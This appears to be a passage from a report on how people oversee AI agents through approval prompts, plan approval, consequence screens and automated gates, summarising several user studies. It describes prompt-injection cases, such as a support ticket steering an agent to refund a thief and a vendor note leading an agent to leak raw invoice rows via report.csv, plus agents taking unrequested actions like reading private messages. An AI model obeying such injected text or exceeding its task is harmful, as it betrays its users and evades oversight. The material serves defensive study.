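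People can check an agent's work carefully and still miss a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on tasks where people found the defect as on tasks where they didn't, so a confident approver is not much safer than an unsure one.

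### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Besides answering approval prompts, a person can oversee an agent by watching it work and stepping in. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) tested this on websites with 16 manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance and fees revealed late. These designs come from a site's owner and contain no injected instructions, but they also steer an agent against its user's interests.

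Participants did some tasks themselves and, for others, watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, which they could pause or skip ahead in to object. The paper's text states that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results table shows people avoiding the manipulation more often in 10, equally often in 4 and less often in 2. The largest gain was with pre-ticked boxes, which 33% avoided when working alone and 80% when overseeing the agent. With forced registration, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. These percentages are rough because the groups were small, probably about a dozen people for each design.

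The gain came more from caution than from recognising manipulation. Participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so escaped manipulations they hadn't identified. However, 66% of answers reported no awareness of manipulation during oversight, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people looked at the product the agent had clicked and ignored the rest of the page. Thirteen participants also had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left less attention for the website.

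An approval screen that shows only the agent's proposed action narrows the person's view in the same way. The employee sees a refund and decides whether it looks reasonable, but the useful evidence may be in an order record that the agent didn't mention.

### Would fewer questions help?

Sandboxes and classifiers can remove most approval prompts, which may reduce fatigue, but people may still judge the remaining ones poorly.

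Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving an AI assistant permission to act, using 113 participants from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised the assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

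| Arrangement | Average questions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model selects the questions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | About 40% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so they made up 70% of its approval requests, compared with 39% when every action needed approval. People still didn't block more. In the rules group, participants chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when asked.

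These results suggest that asking people fewer questions is not enough, though it could still help, since a session of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to set in. The unrequested actions also weren't attacks, and some were things a person might welcome. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts these approvals as failures to block, but the participants may simply have liked the idea.

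Anthropic's figures suggest a similar limit. If showing fewer prompts kept every tester as alert as testers are early in a session, the catch rate would be only about 17%. The bigger benefit of fewer prompts is that a person who gets three a day has time to investigate each one, provided the screen shows them something they can check.

### Approving a plan

People reject plans far more often than single commands, so an operator might ask for approval of the plan and let the agent carry it out. Checking early can also catch a mistake before the agent builds more work on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made ordinary mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster when they confirmed at points during the task than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred confirming during the task.

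Plan approval works less well against injected instructions, because the agent usually reads them after the user has approved the plan. For example, a user may approve a plan to read a support ticket and draft a reply, and the ticket may then instruct the agent to send a refund to a thief. The approval protects the shop only if a gate then holds the agent to the plan and blocks new kinds of action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experienced developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But unless the plan is enforced, a web page the agent reads later may mislead it into doing something else.

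### Showing consequences instead of commands

Many approval prompts give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested a remedy for a harder version of this problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Some steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and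 the file name is ordinary, so the request is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of every tool call and tracks what each file was made from. If the agent writes a file z from inputs x and y, then

ancestry(z) ⊇ ancestry(x) ∪ ancestry(y),

so report.csv keeps its link to the raw rows whatever the agent calls it. This resembles the labels in FIDES, but here the record also supplies evidence for a person. The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction, displays the exact transfer, and states the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would give them to the auditor. It links that statement to the recorded steps and leaves the verdict to the reviewer.

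Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about harmful ones, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
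| Adds the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts by consequence may have helped further. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the consequence screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, each screen had 7 harmful approvals out of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

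People who saw only the exact arguments approved 43% of harmful requests. This qualifies the results of Kodathala and colleagues, who found that language models refused nearly every attack when code wrote the description from the call. Most of those attacks were visible in the call itself, while two thirds of the harmful requests here could be recognised only with some history.

The volunteers also had favourable conditions, since half the requests were harmful and every consequence statement was correct. If a statement is wrong, a reviewer who has learned to rely on the screen may approve a harmful request because it looks harmless. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this but haven't yet done so.

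The consequence screen was better than the short description, but people needed 17 seconds more per decision to read it, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone with 100 daily requests. Few people would keep that up. An operator who wants people to read the consequences therefore also has to send them fewer requests.

Code can use the same record to reduce the number of requests people have to review. Hossain and colleagues used it in a gate that, without asking anyone, blocked any action it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess. With two small open models as agents, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other, in 120 attack runs each. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest sending a person only the cases where the record is incomplete, with the missing evidence named.

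Interrupting people when suspicious output appears has also shown some benefit. In the study by Li and colleagues, 25% of participants who were interrupted by a dialog noticed a problem, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only the opening disclaimer. Most people therefore missed the problem even with the dialog. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183 and 60 in another.

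### Should a person be the last line of defence?

Many security specialists now want automated checks to replace human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) cites scale as the reason, since companies expect to run thousands of agents. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people rely too much on automated suggestions, so they should audit the rules that govern agents instead of individual transactions. It adds that a strategy has already failed if it depends on someone spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log.

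Speed is another argument against relying on human approval, though it applies less widely. In Witts (2026), *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, Google Cloud's chief operating officer calls a human in the loop "just too slow" against attacks run by agents. This concerns defending a network against an intruder who moves in seconds, whereas a request such as a refund can wait an hour for approval.

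The opposing view is that some acts are too consequential to leave to a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to supervise it while it runs. But they doubt that this works well now. They say "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to judge the agents. They want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper doesn't test these measures on agents.

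The two sides often recommend similar arrangements. Security leaders quoted in IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) would automate reversible, high-volume work and keep human approval for high-risk actions. ISACA's *RSA 2026* describes an emerging model in which a person must approve a financial transfer or code release with a cryptographic signature, as in the separate-device designs. Anthropic, which has done the most to replace approval prompts, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

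The evidence for automating routine screening is strong. People who must judge a long stream of commands miss most of the dangerous ones, while a classifier catches most of them. The evidence that people do well on rare, irreversible acts is much weaker. The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was rare, which seems to be part of why people missed it. None of these studies tested someone who gets a few important requests a month, with the full evidence and time to check it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states that, at a minimum, the person must get the right evidence before the action takes effect. Rare approvals that meet this standard might work well, but this has not yet been shown.

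### What a person knows

The best reason to ask a person is that they may have information the monitor lacks. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode were mistakes about consent, and the user knows whether "clean up the pull request" was meant to include overwriting a colleague's work.

In Wauters' game, 45.9% of players approved a command that displayed a settings file from the programmer's own computer. Only some programmers keep passwords in that file, so here too the right answer depends on whose computer it is. Unlike the computer's owner, a player can't know whether the file contains passwords.

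Anthropic's testers were working on someone else's project and had no private knowledge of it, so the study compared people with a classifier at recognising dangerous text, which is the part of approving requests that least needs a person. The study didn't measure how well people answer questions about their own intentions, such as whether job abc123 is theirs to cancel.

People can also get information that isn't in the request. No monitor can determine from the thief's ticket whether the customer has changed banks, but an employee can phone the customer and ask.

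The shop's approval screen should therefore ask for that fact. An "Approve refund" button leads the employee to judge whether the request looks reasonable, and the thief wrote it to look reasonable. The screen could instead show the customer's phone number from the shop's records and ask the employee to call and type in the account number the customer reads out. Code would compare that number with the account in the held refund. A hurried employee could still copy the number from the ticket, but they would have to pretend they had made the call, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing a button.
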